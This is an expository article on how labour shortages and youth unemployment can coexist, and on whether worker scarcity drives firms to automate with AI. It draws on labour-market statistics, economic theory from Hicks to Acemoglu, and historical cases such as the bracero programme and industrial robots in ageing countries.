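# Labour Shortages, Youth Unemployment and Automation by AI

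## How can labour shortages and youth unemployment exist at the same time?

Labour economists have long asked how the supply of workers affects the use of machines. The question has returned in the 2020s under confusing conditions. Employers in many rich countries report that they cannot find nurses, engineers or drivers, yet unemployment among people in their early twenties is rising in many of the same countries. Meanwhile, companies have begun to hand office work to AI, mainly to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, summarise, translate and code.

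A country can have a shortage of workers and a shortage of jobs at the same time because national totals combine vacancies and job seekers that do not match.

### The terms

A labour shortage exists when employers cannot fill vacancies at the pay and conditions they offer. A care home that finds nobody at the minimum wage might find ten people if it paid a third more, so it is fair to ask whether it had a shortage or just a bad offer. Labour market tightness is the number of vacancies per unemployed person, so a town with 50 open jobs and 100 unemployed people has a tightness of 0.5.

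The youth unemployment rate is the share of people aged 15 to 24 without a job among those who are working or looking for work. If a town has 1,000 people of that age, with 400 working, 100 looking and 500 studying full time, the rate is 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. The NEET rate is the share of the whole age group who are not in employment, education or training (NEET). A 19-year-old who has left school and given up looking for work is a NEET but is not counted as unemployed, while a student looking for a weekend job is counted as unemployed despite being in education.

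A job is made up of tasks. A clinic receptionist, for example, answers calls, books appointments and calms angry visitors. Automation means using machines or software to do tasks that workers did before, such as using an online calendar to book appointments. A technology substitutes for workers when it lowers demand for their labour, and complements them when it raises that demand. The calendar substitutes for receptionists if the clinic then needs only one instead of two, but complements them if easier booking brings in so many patients that the clinic hires a third.

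AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or already does. Translators are highly exposed and roofers hardly at all. The estimate does not measure job losses, since highly exposed translators could lose their work or get through twice as much of it.

### The picture in 2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, counted 67 million unemployed people aged 15 to 24 in 2025, a rate of 12.4 per cent. Its *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026*, as summarised by the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development, also puts the number of young people not in employment, education or training (NEETs) at more than 257 million, or 20 per cent of the age group. The two counts imply that at least 190 million NEETs, roughly three in four, are not counted as unemployed.

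The recent rise in youth unemployment is small. The rate reached a two-decade low in 2023, according to UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026), and was 12.3 per cent in 2024. The rise is notable because some of the steepest increases were in high-income countries, as The Jakarta Post's *World youth unemployment rate rose last year* (2026) reported. Human Resources Director's *Global skill shortages persist as youth unemployment climbs* (2026) reports that in 18 countries, including Canada, the UK and the US, unemployment at ages 20 to 24 reached its highest level in a decade, excluding the pandemic years. It also reports that between September 2025 and September 2026 the youth rate rose 1.6 percentage points in France and 1.3 in Austria but fell half a point in the US.

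Workers as a whole have seen less change. The ILO expected global unemployment to hold at about 4.9 per cent in 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*).

Hiring is easier for employers than it was three years ago, but it is still difficult. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2026) compared labour market tightness across 27 member countries, most of them rich. In the first quarter of 2026, tightness was higher than a year earlier in only five: Estonia, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain. In most countries it had fallen to about its late-2019 level or below. But tightness had been rising for years before late 2019, and the average is still higher than in most of the pre-pandemic decade and at comparable stages of the business cycle. In the EU, one in six industrial firms and one in five service firms still said that a lack of labour limited their production.

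The evidence on which workers are missing is less clear. *Mapping Skill Shortages in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2026) found the most pronounced shortages among ICT specialists, scientists and engineers, health professionals and teachers, with surpluses more common in lower-skilled occupations. But a lack of high-skilled workers doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because *Labour shortages and labour market inequalities*, another OECD study, lists transport, hospitality and construction alongside health care as sectors with persistently high shortages. The Employment Outlook also found no visible relation between a sector's typical pay and how much its labour market had tightened since 2015.

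The conflict comes partly from the units being compared, since a hotel or a hospital employs people in many occupations, and partly from measurement. The European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe (ESDE) 2023* acknowledges that no available method gives a single reliable estimate of how many vacancies stay open because of a shortage. An employer who complains of missing skills may instead be recruiting badly or paying too little.

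### Why the jobless do not fill the vacancies

Take an invented country with 100 vacancies and 100 unemployed people, so that tightness is exactly 1. If anyone could do any job anywhere, unemployment would vanish within weeks. Suppose instead that the vacancies look like this:

| Vacancies | What the job requires | Jobseekers who fit | Hired | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nursing posts | A nursing licence | 5 | 5 | 20 |
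| 20 software posts | Three years' experience | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 35 care-home night shifts | Accepting nights at the pay offered | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 junior office and shop jobs | Living in or near the capital | 75, of whom 30 live there | 20 | 0 |
| Total: 100 | | 100 | 45 | 55 |

Forty-five people find work, which leaves 55 posts open and 55 people jobless. Of the jobless, 45 are in the provinces and ten are in the capital, where they lost out to other applicants for the junior jobs. Tightness is still 1. Most of the jobless would probably be young, because young people are the least likely to have a licence or three years' experience.

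Real economies show each of these barriers, including mismatched skills. The OECD's *Global Forum on Productivity at 10* calculates that in 2022, near the post-pandemic peak, nearly every sector would have had to recruit jobseekers from other sectors to fill its vacancies, compared with about half of sectors in 2019. Even if every unemployed person from ICT and professional services had found a job there, about 6 per cent of those sectors' vacancies would have stayed open. In 2010, by contrast, jobseekers outnumbered vacancies in most sectors. This kind of mismatch matters most when labour is scarce overall, so it explains less of the problem in years when employers are hiring little.

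The OECD economists offer several reasons why firms short of staff don't simply raise pay. Firms find raises hard to reverse and may expect the extra demand to fade. Paying newcomers more annoys existing staff. Some firms also face so little competition for workers that they can hold pay down, which economists call monopsony power. In *The firm side of labour shortages*, Filippucci, Laengle and Marcolin surveyed employers in 34 OECD countries, Brazil and South Africa. They found that low-productivity firms lack staff because of lower wages and poorer conditions, while high-productivity firms lack specific skills. Training helps to fill skills gaps but doesn't fix low wages or poor conditions.

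Poor working conditions can put people off as much as low pay does. Around 40 per cent of transport firms with shortages cite long or unsociable hours. Jobs and Skills Australia (2026), a government agency, attributes shortages in care and service work to low pay, poor conditions and trouble keeping staff. Australia's youth unemployment rate was 9.1 per cent in December 2025.

Distance can also keep unemployed people from filling vacancies. In over half of OECD countries, employment rates in small regions can differ by more than 20 percentage points, and the OECD notes that few people move from the weak regions to the strong ones. Those who do move are often the most employable, leaving behind the people who have the most trouble finding work. High housing costs in the strong regions make moving harder, especially for people without savings. Occupational licences protect patients and customers,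 but they also reduce the number of applicants and can stop qualified people from working across a border.

The demand for experience is a particular problem for young people, who cannot gain it without a first job. Eurofound's *Tight labour markets threaten EU growth, innovation and long-term goals* reports that people changing jobs, rather than the unemployed, increasingly fill the EU's vacancies. Each person who changes jobs leaves an opening, and a series of such moves can end with a beginner being hired, but only if each employer along the way replaces the person who left. Employers in the United States are now reluctant to do so, and hiring there has fallen to its lowest level in a decade. Research that the OECD cites shows that firms cut entry-level hiring most in a downturn.

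Economists use the Beveridge curve, which plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate, to detect worsening mismatch between workers and jobs. Booms and slumps move a country along the curve. If there are more vacancies than there used to be at the same unemployment rate, the curve has shifted outward and the market is matching people to jobs less well. The US and euro area curves shifted outward after the 2008 financial crisis, which researchers attributed to skill mismatch and, in Europe, to widening regional gaps in unemployment. Both curves moved again during the pandemic but have since returned roughly to where they were before it. Both economies match people to jobs less well than they did twenty years ago, but matching does not seem to have worsened again when young people's prospects did.

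### Forecasts of a shrinking workforce

Much of the argument about AI and scarce labour relies on demographers' projections for the 2030s. In *The pig in the python*, published in *PNAS*, Ruggles (2026) calculated the net change in the US labour force for each decade since 1910. Growth peaked at almost 25 million workers in the 1970s, when the baby boomers came of age and many more women took paid work. Ruggles projects that the labour force will shrink in the 2030s. The CHRO Association's *The US workforce is shrinking*, written for chief human resources officers, gives his totals as a gain of 9.1 million workers in the ten years to 2030, followed by a loss of 2.1 million in the ten years to 2040.

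The projection starts from the 2024 population and holds death rates, net immigration and labour-force participation at each age constant. Deaths hardly affect the result, and the Americans who will be of working age in 2040 are already born. Immigration is the weakest assumption. Ruggles also ran the projection with net immigration rising from 410,000 in 2025 to 2.2 million a year by 2030 and 2.4 million in 2040, which adds 9.7 million workers in the 2030s. That would turn the loss into a gain of about 7.6 million, still the smallest since the 1930s. The evidence for an end to rapid labour-force growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a decline.

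Other forecasts are similar, and none shows a collapse. The Kansas City Fed expects the US labour force to decline slightly by 2030 and more by 2045. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, expects it to fall by 0.7 per cent between 2025 and 2040. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, projects the number of people aged 20 to 64 rather than the number of workers. It expects this group to grow from 203.0 million in 2025 to 206.5 million in 2035, or to shrink to 199.8 million with no net immigration.

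The employers' federation BusinessEurope expects, in its *Analysis of labour and skills shortages*, that the EU's working-age population, 264 million in 2021, will shrink by another 35 million by 2050. It also expects the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age, to rise from 33 to 60 by 2100.

Population figures alone can be a poor guide to labour shortages. In 1978 the demographer Richard Easterlin predicted that smaller generations would raise young men's wages by 1984. Their wages kept falling, with one interruption in the 1990s, and in 2015 were 25 per cent below their 1973 level. Ruggles attributes this to baby boomers keeping their jobs until they retired, so he counts net entries to the workforce over five decades instead of comparing age groups at one moment. His index fits the wage record well, but he already knew that record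 when he built it.

Countries can also draw more people into work. The OECD economists estimate that in many cases matching the employment rates of the best-performing countries could more than offset the effect of ageing. The timing of ageing also does little to help people looking for a first job today, because by Ruggles's own count the number of young US-born people entering the labour force reaches a second peak in the 2020s.

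### Three positions

After its 45 hires, the invented country has 55 vacancies and 55 unemployed people. If AI then does the work of the 15 open software posts, vacancies fall to 40, unemployment stays at 55 and nobody loses a job. If it does the work of the 20 juniors instead, vacancies stay at 55 and unemployment rises to 75. Tightness is about 0.73 in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence about which tasks AI does and whose tasks they were. People who look at the same national figures hold three quite different positions.

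Some expect AI to fill the gaps that missing workers leave. In *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, Bove (2026) describes Trump betting on this, and the CHRO Association draws a similar conclusion from Ruggles. *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, by Dorville, Filippucci and Marcolin, offers some support. It found across 26 OECD countries that the spread of labour-substituting AI reduces shortages, while ageing adds to them only over time. For AI to fill the gaps, scarcity must also push firms to automate, which is a question of theory and history. AI must also be able to do the work that is going undone, and it is not obvious that it can cover, for example, night shifts in a care home. Ruggles allows that AI might sharply cut the demand for workers, but thinks it possible, even probable, that demographic change will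 outweigh such effects.

Others expect AI to displace people who are trying to enter work. The ILO says AI already makes it harder to find a first job, according to Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026), and it warned against underestimating the risk, according to Human Resources Director's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*. The reasoning is that beginners in offices do much of the drafting, looking up and checking that LLMs do well, and that an employer can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anybody. The ILO estimates that 6.1 per cent of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are highly exposed to AI. If that is right, AI cannot yet account for most youth unemployment worldwide, though it could matter a good deal for graduates in rich countries, where the payroll studies disagree about its effect.

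The OECD attributes youth unemployment mostly to a weak economy and older trends. In every country it analysed, the gap between young graduates' unemployment and everyone else's has been widening since before the pandemic, and so before firms had LLMs. Slow hiring affects young people first because they are more often looking for work or on temporary contracts. The OECD also points to longer-term changes. Firms are sending digital work abroad and asking for proven skills where a degree used to be enough, and older workers are staying longer in management jobs. The OECD's argument depends on timing, and it calls its conclusion preliminary because broad averages could hide large losses in particular occupations.

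## Why would a shortage of workers lead firms to automate?

The hope that AI will fill vacancies rests on an old idea in economics, that when workers become scarce they become expensive, and firms look for ways to do without them. In some circumstances, though, a shortage of workers slows new technology down, and economists took almost eighty years to work out when the idea is true.

### From Hicks to the spinning jenny

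In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks called a change in the relative prices of labour and capital "itself a spur to invention", and expected inventors to economise on whichever had become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which in his view explained why most inventions saved labour. Hicks also thought that high wages might prompt engineers to look for new methods, and that they might find one cheap enough to have been profitable even at the old wages. He thought that only inventions of this sort could really threaten workers' incomes, and that they were uncommon.

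In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the 19th century because American labour was expensive and scarce. Robert Allen gave a related explanation for the Industrial Revolution in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). He argued that wages in 18th-century Britain were unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so machines that used coal and capital to save labour were profitable there but not elsewhere.

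Allen's best-known case is the spinning jenny, a hand-turned machine that let one woman spin on many spindles at once. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) calculated its return for a woman spinning cotton at home. A spinning wheel cost a shilling or less. A 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings, which was 134 days' pay for an English spinner, and a French spinner would have needed 311 days' pay to buy one. Allen assumed that the jenny tripled output per hour and that women spun for 40 per cent of a full day, 250 days a year. This equals 100 full days a year with a wheel, and the jenny saved about 67 of them. Over the machine's ten-year life, the wages saved gave an English buyer a return of 38 per cent a year and a French buyer 2.5 per cent. Allen estimated a loss for India, where the data are much thinner. Other investments returned about 15 per cent, so the jenny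 was worth buying only in England. Britain had some 20,000 jennies by 1788, and France had about 900 in 1790.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, pointed out that Allen's calculation assumes the spinner makes the same amount of yarn as before and leaves her expensive machine idle for most of the year. If she spins for the same 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France, and the jenny is profitable in both countries. They kept Allen's wages and prices, so the whole difference comes from how the spinner uses the time she saves. A firm that buys AI also has to choose between doing the same work in fewer hours and doing more work in the same hours.

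Other historians doubt that British wages were high in the trades and places that mechanised. Humphries and Schneider (2019) found that hand spinning was low-wage work, mostly done by women and children. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that industry grew in places that began with low wages and good mechanical skills. Allen answered Humphries and Schneider with new evidence on spinners' productivity and earnings, and maintains that his thesis holds. The jenny therefore illustrates well how wages can determine whether a machine is profitable, but it is weak evidence that they did so in 1770.

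### When AI costs less than the worker

The same comparison works for AI. Suppose a task takes a worker one hour. An AI system can do it for 2 units of currency, but a worker must then spend a quarter of an hour checking the result. The firm therefore pays either the hourly wage or 2 plus a quarter of the hourly wage.

| Hourly wage | Cost by hand | Cost with AI at 2 per task | Cost with AI at 0.2 per task |
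|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 0.70 |
| 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 20 | 7 | 5.20 |
| 24 | 24 | 8 | 6.20 |

At a wage of 20 the firm automates, because automating costs 7 instead of 20. At a wage of 2 it doesn't, because automating would cost 2.50 instead of 2. The two methods cost the same at a wage of about 2.67, which is the price of the AI (2) divided by the share of the worker's time that it saves (three-quarters).

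If a shortage raises wages by a fifth, a wage of 2.50 rises to 3, which crosses the threshold, and the firm switches to AI. A wage of 20 rises to 24, but the firm would have used AI anyway. A shortage changes the decision only when the wage is already close to the threshold. When the price of AI falls to 0.2 per task, the threshold falls to about 0.27, and the firm automates at every wage in the table. The cheaper AI becomes, the less a firm's decision to use it depends on whether workers are scarce. At that price, AI resembles the inventions that worried Hicks, because it is profitable to use even where wages have not risen.

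The steam engine went through a similar change. Early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, so they were worthwhile only where coal was nearly free. British engineers eventually cut this to 2 pounds, and according to Allen it then paid to use them anywhere, even where coal was expensive.

A shortage of workers still matters when AI is cheap, for two reasons. The first is the setup cost. Suppose a firm must spend 13,000 to connect the AI to its systems and has 1,000 of these tasks a year. With AI at 2 per task, the firm recovers the money in a year at a wage of 20, and in under ten months at a wage of 24. By raising wages, a shortage may therefore bring automation forward, even if it would have happened anyway.

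The other is checking, and some tasks need far more of it than others. If a worker must spend 54 minutes checking each hour's worth of AI output, the threshold at a price of 2 rises to a wage of 20, and a shortage could determine whether firms automate in a rich country too. If checking takes as long as doing the task by hand, no wage is high enough to make the AI worthwhile.

### What else a firm short of staff can do

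Firms short of workers can raise pay instead of automating, but each extra hour of work can then cost much more than the new wage. Suppose a firm has 50 workers on 20 an hour and could attract five more by offering 22. Existing staff would resent newcomers who earn more, so the firm pays everyone 22. It then spends 110 an hour on the five newcomers and another 100 on raises for existing staff, which comes to 42 for each extra hour of work. The firm would compare the cost of AI with 42 rather than 22, so a shortage can make automation attractive even when the published wage has hardly changed.

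A firm can also recruit workers from abroad or send the work there. Hiring migrants at the local wage of 20 doesn't bring the cost of a task below the 7 that it costs with AI, so recruiting them makes most sense for work that AI can't do, such as lifting a patient. A contractor in another country who pays 2 an hour can do the task by hand for 2, which is cheaper than using AI at home even when the AI itself costs only 0.2. Both options give the firm more workers to draw on and less reason to automate at home.

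Finally, a firm that cannot find workers can do less. A restaurant may close on Mondays, or a hospital may let its waiting list grow. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2025), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, list longer vacancies, greater reliance on under-qualified staff and abandoned projects among the consequences of skill shortages. In a 2019 survey of German firms, about 15 per cent said that trouble finding qualified people had delayed innovation projects. Skill shortages can also delay automation, because somebody has to install the AI and adapt the work to it. A firm that cannot hire enough clerks may also lack the software engineers it needs to automate their work.

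A firm that turns work away loses profit, though, so AI can be worth buying even when it costs more per task than a worker. In the earlier example with a wage of 2, a task costs 2 by hand and 2.50 with AI. Suppose customers pay 3 per task and the firm can find only ten workers. By hand they complete ten tasks an hour, which leaves 10 after wages. With AI they can check 40 tasks an hour, so the firm takes in 120, pays 80 for the AI and 20 in wages, and keeps 20. Its profit doubles with the more expensive method because each hour of labour now produces four times as much. This works only if customers want 40 tasks an hour, and a shrinking population may mean fewer customers as well as fewer workers.

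### When scarcity discourages new technology

Neither Hicks nor Habakkuk had shown that a shortage of workers must speed up technological progress across the whole economy. It could plausibly slow progress, because fewer workers means fewer people to use a new tool, and higher wages leave firms less profit to invest. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, showed that whether scarcity speeds or slows progress depends on how the technology changes the value of an additional worker.

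He calls a technology strongly labour-saving if improving it lowers the value of what an additional worker would produce, and strongly labour-complementary if improving it raises that value. Labour scarcity encourages advances in strongly labour-saving technology and discourages advances in strongly labour-complementary technology.

In a warehouse, a robot that collects items from the shelves makes an additional human picker less valuable. Likewise, each picker the warehouse already has makes an additional robot less valuable, so a shortage of pickers makes robots a better buy and helps the company that makes them. A headset that directs pickers to the right shelf makes each of them more valuable, but a warehouse with half the pickers needs half the headsets. A shortage would therefore shrink the headset company's market and give it less reason to improve its product.

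Economists had missed this partly because of the models they used. In the most common ones, new technology multiplies what everyone can produce, so it always makes an additional worker more valuable, and a shortage of workers can only slow it down. Acemoglu found that shortages tend to encourage new technology in models where machines take over particular tasks. Firms in these models rank tasks from the easiest to mechanise to the hardest, and use machines up to the point where a machine costs as much as a worker. This is the threshold from the AI example, applied to every task in the economy. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, machines take over more tasks.

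Wages have risen enormously over two centuries of technological advance, which seems to count against Acemoglu's argument that new machines can make workers less valuable. He answers that the immediate and long-run effects can differ. A firm that automates one more task today lowers the value of an additional worker today, but the knowledge it gains also makes later production more efficient, so wages can grow over time. He shows with a model that both effects can occur together, but this doesn't establish that the real economy works that way. He left that as an open empirical question and thought the answer might vary by period and industry.

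Faster automation also does not guarantee higher output. In one of his numerical examples, setting a minimum wage of 5 when the market wage is 4 cuts employment almost by half and raises the level of labour-saving technology from 0.75 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Total output falls when machines account for nearly all of the final stage of production, and rises when they account for very little of it.

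### From one firm to the whole economy

Birth rates have fallen across the world, which makes young workers scarcer. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, use a version of the 2010 model to ask how this affects gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. In the model, younger workers (L), older workers (H) and capital (K) produce output together with an index of technology, θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1. Younger workers compete with capital for tasks. Older workers do different tasks, and the economists treat them as skilled. Total output is:

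Y = q^α × F(L, K, H, θ)^(1 − α)

Here q is the quantity of machines that embody the technology, F is what workers and capital contribute at that level of technology, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how important the machines are.

A single company designs the technology and sells the machines. At the price that earns it the most, firms buy a quantity of machines equal to F, so total output simplifies to F. The company's profit from selling machines is α(1 − α) × F, and it pays a design cost, Γ (gamma), for each unit of θ. It keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would bring in only as much as it costs:

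α(1 − α) × (the output that a little more θ would add) = Γ

Because α(1 − α) is at most a quarter, the company collects at most a quarter of the output that its last improvement creates, so it stops improving the technology too early. A small push from outside can therefore raise output, which it could not do if the company already chose the technology that was best for the whole economy.

In a competitive market, each young worker earns what he or she adds to output, so losing 1 per cent of young workers directly lowers GDP by 1 per cent of the share they receive. If they receive 0.4 of GDP, a 10 per cent fall in their number directly lowers GDP by 4 per cent. But if the technology is labour-saving, having fewer young workers makes each improvement more valuable, so the company raises θ and GDP recovers some of the loss.

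How much it recovers depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another in percentage terms. The first is the percentage by which the value of an additional young worker's output falls when θ rises by 1 per cent. It is high when machines are close substitutes for young workers. The second is the percentage by which the gain from further technology falls when θ rises by 1 per cent. It is high when the best uses of automation run out quickly. The result is:

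percentage change in GDP = percentage change in young workers × their share of GDP × (1 − first elasticity ÷ second elasticity)

For instance, if the first elasticity is 0.3 and the second is 0.6, their ratio is 0.5 and technology makes up for half of the loss. The table shows what happens when the number of young workers falls by 10 per cent and their share of GDP is 0.4.

| Ratio of the elasticities | Change in GDP | Change in GDP per young worker |
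|---|---|---|
| 0 (no technology response) | −4% | +6.7% |
| 0.5 | −2% | +8.9% |
| 1 | 0 | +11.1% |
| 1.2 | +0.8% | +12% |

Above a ratio of 1, a country with fewer young workers produces more in total than it would have done with all of them.

The standard growth model, which the American economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, predicts a worse outcome. In that model, technology does not respond to the number of workers, but capital does. Machines and buildings earn less when fewer people use them, so investors end up holding less capital. The loss of output is therefore larger than the young workers' share of GDP alone would imply. If capital receives 0.35 of GDP and shrinks in line with output, the 10 per cent fall in young workers reduces GDP by about 6 per cent in the long run, compared with 4 per cent if capital stayed the same. In the 2026 model, capital can grow instead, since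 automation raises the demand for it.

In the table's last column, GDP per young worker rises in every row, even the one where technology does nothing, because each remaining young worker has more capital and a larger number of experienced colleagues. Higher output per worker in an ageing country is therefore poor evidence that a shortage of workers has caused automation. Total GDP and the amount of capital are better tests, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower birth rates have reduced neither.

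The model does not include timing, so it cannot show whether the technology would arrive within five years or fifty. It also does not set a value for the ratio of the elasticities, on which its conclusions depend.

For AI, the biggest uncertainty is whose work it replaces. The economists assume that automation replaces younger workers and helps older ones, and they cite evidence that younger workers do more of the tasks that industrial machinery can take over. Language models do different tasks. Carioli and colleagues cite some experiments in which generative AI raised productivity most among less experienced staff. If AI makes beginners more valuable to employers, a smaller generation of beginners would weaken the incentive to develop it. If AI does beginners' work for them, a shortage of beginners would strengthen that incentive.

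## What happened when workers became scarce in the past?

Theory leaves open how strongly and how quickly firms respond to a shortage of workers. The most useful evidence comes from occasions when workers disappeared for reasons that had little to do with technology. If machines spread afterwards, the shortage was probably the cause.

### Mexican farm workers and the tomato harvester

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, on contracts that typically ran from six weeks to six months. After the Second World War the programme grew to almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration argued that braceros held down the wages of American farm workers, and in March 1962 it made them much more expensive to hire. The Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964.

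Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American farm workers benefited. They collected the number of braceros in each state from government archives, and grouped 46 states by the share of seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. The share was above 20 per cent in six states, including California and Texas, lower in 17 and zero in 23. The first six lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, so if scarcity raised pay, wages should have risen faster there than elsewhere.

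The economists calculated that in a state where braceros were 30 per cent of the workforce, wages would have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had changed nothing, and by about 3 per cent if they had only bought more of the equipment they already used. The estimates instead imply a fall of about 2.5 per cent, which could easily be chance, and the margin of error allows for a rise of at most 1.4 per cent. Farms did not hire more American seasonal workers either. Illegal immigration doesn't seem to explain this, at least in the first years. Official records show that over 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests did not jump afterwards.

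Many growers bought machines. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled each worker's output, but few growers wanted them while braceros were available. California's growers adopted them very quickly once the bracero programme ended, while Ohio's growers, who had employed almost no braceros, did not. Only these two states have yearly records of tomato mechanisation, so the comparison is narrow, though Clemens and colleagues found signs of the same change in cotton and sugar beet.

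Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers and citrus had no such machine and depended on hand picking. Production of five of these six crops fell sharply in the exposed states and stayed down.

The threshold that decides whether a firm buys AI also explains the flat wages. If some growers pick by hand and others by machine, the two methods must cost about the same at the going wage. When pickers leave, any rise in pay makes it worthwhile for more growers to switch to machines, which stops the rise. So scarcity may not raise wages at all where a machine is already on the market.

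Support for the bracero programme in Congress dropped sharply in 1963, but only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that the machines came first and growers stopped defending the programme because they no longer needed it.

### French counties after the First World War

The tomato harvester existed before the labour shortage, so it doesn't show whether scarcity also leads people to invent things. In *Escaping Labor Scarcity*, Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres (2025) study this question by comparing French counties that lost more young men in the First World War with counties that lost fewer, treating the local differences in deaths as close to random.

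They estimate that the deaths led to 6,000 additional patents in the 15 years after the war, mostly for labour-saving technology. That is about as many as the French filed in an average pre-war year, so it amounts to roughly 7 per cent more patents each year. Wages also grew faster where more men had died, and farms there adopted more machines. Although the shortage gave people everywhere a reason to invent, patenting rose only in counties where people had been well educated before the war and so were able to do it.

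French employers also hired other workers. *The Missing Men*, a study of the same war's effects on women, found that more women took jobs in the départements with heavier losses, partly because single women married later. Women's wages fell in manufacturing and domestic service, and firms only slightly increased their stock of equipment. The shortage of workers was therefore smaller than the death toll suggests, which may be why the response in patents was modest.

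### Ageing countries and industrial robots

Most shortages build up slowly as populations age. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, asked whether ageing leads manufacturers to install robots. They used counts of industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014, which the International Federation of Robotics collects by surveying suppliers. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and the UN's forecast for 2025. They used a forecast because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to think about its future workforce.

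Robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of countries that aged faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half. After allowing for region, income, schooling and population, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a 10-point rise in the ageing ratio, say from 0.30 to 0.40, was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the period. Germany is ageing faster than the United States, and by their estimate, that difference accounts for half of the gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

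Causation could also run the other way, since a country may age faster if robots take factory jobs and fewer young migrants come. Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by using the birth rate between 1950 and 1985 as an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that helps to separate cause from correlation. Later purchases of robots cannot have changed those earlier birth rates. The results were very similar.

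The response was stronger in industries that depended more on workers under 56, such as heavy manufacturing, construction and utilities. It was also stronger in industries where robots could do more of the work, such as cars, electronics, machinery and chemicals. Ageing countries also imported more automatic welders and other automated machines, but not more hand-operated machine tools or computers. Firms were replacing people who did physical production work.

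### Birth rates and income since 1950

Acemoglu and colleagues tested their model of baby busts over a much longer period. A country's birth rate in 1950 largely determined how many 20-year-olds it had in 1970, so they compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020, holding constant each country's income and its numbers of younger and older adults in 1970.

A birth rate one percentage point lower, such as three births a year per 100 people instead of four, was associated with 26.8 per cent higher GDP per working-age adult by 2020. In the main table, which covers 107 countries, the figure is 23 per cent. Total GDP was about the same, so fewer adults produced as much. The difference appeared only after the smaller generation had reached working age, as expected if having fewer workers caused it.

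They also studied 722 local labour markets in the United States. Where the birth rate was one point lower in 1940, wages grew about 15 per cent more between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. The effect is smaller than between countries because low birth rates did not last as long in any one place. Thirty years after the smaller generation started work, local employment was 7 per cent lower, compared with a 16 per cent gap in working-age population between countries.

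The country estimate seems too high. The US birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below Mexico's, and the economists calculate that this gap explains 74 per cent of the difference in growth between the two countries since 1970. That would leave only about a quarter for schools, government, trade and all other differences between them.

To keep total GDP unchanged, something had to replace the missing workers' output. Workers receive about 0.6 of GDP, so a workforce 16 per cent smaller directly lowers GDP by about 9.6 per cent. The economists estimate that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, was about 15 per cent higher by then, which would be more than enough to offset the loss. However, this measure also includes gains from better schools or government, if low-birth countries had those too.

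Patents are more direct evidence of new technology. In countries with a birth rate one point lower, the share of patents in computing and information technology was about 10 percentage points higher. The shares of patents from labour-intensive industries and patents for automation were also higher, but chance could explain both differences. The result was weakest for automation patents, which are closest to the theory. After 25 years, the share of high-tech goods in these countries' exports was also about 12 percentage points higher, though high-tech industries do not necessarily save labour.

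Acemoglu and colleagues tested other explanations. Smaller families might let more women take paid work, but among the 38 countries with data, women's participation rose more where birth rates were higher. Parents with fewer children might educate them better. In US localities with lower birth rates, the share of young adults with degrees was two percentage points higher, but that would account for only about 1.5 percentage points of a wage gain of more than 10 per cent. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that low birth rates moved workers from farms to factories. The standard growth model doesn't fit either, because capital did not shrink in the countries with lower birth rates.

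### Soldiers and civilians in the Second World War

A low birth rate makes a population both smaller and older, so these comparisons cannot show which of the two matters. Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects. Civilians died at all ages, while soldiers were mostly young men. In 18 countries with records by age, military deaths reduced the proportion of young adults in 1955 and civilian deaths did not.

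Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 per cent of the 1935 population were associated with about 9 per cent higher income per person in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with 3.6 per cent lower income, although that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists conclude that a scarcity of young workers spurs technology, but that a smaller population alone does not.

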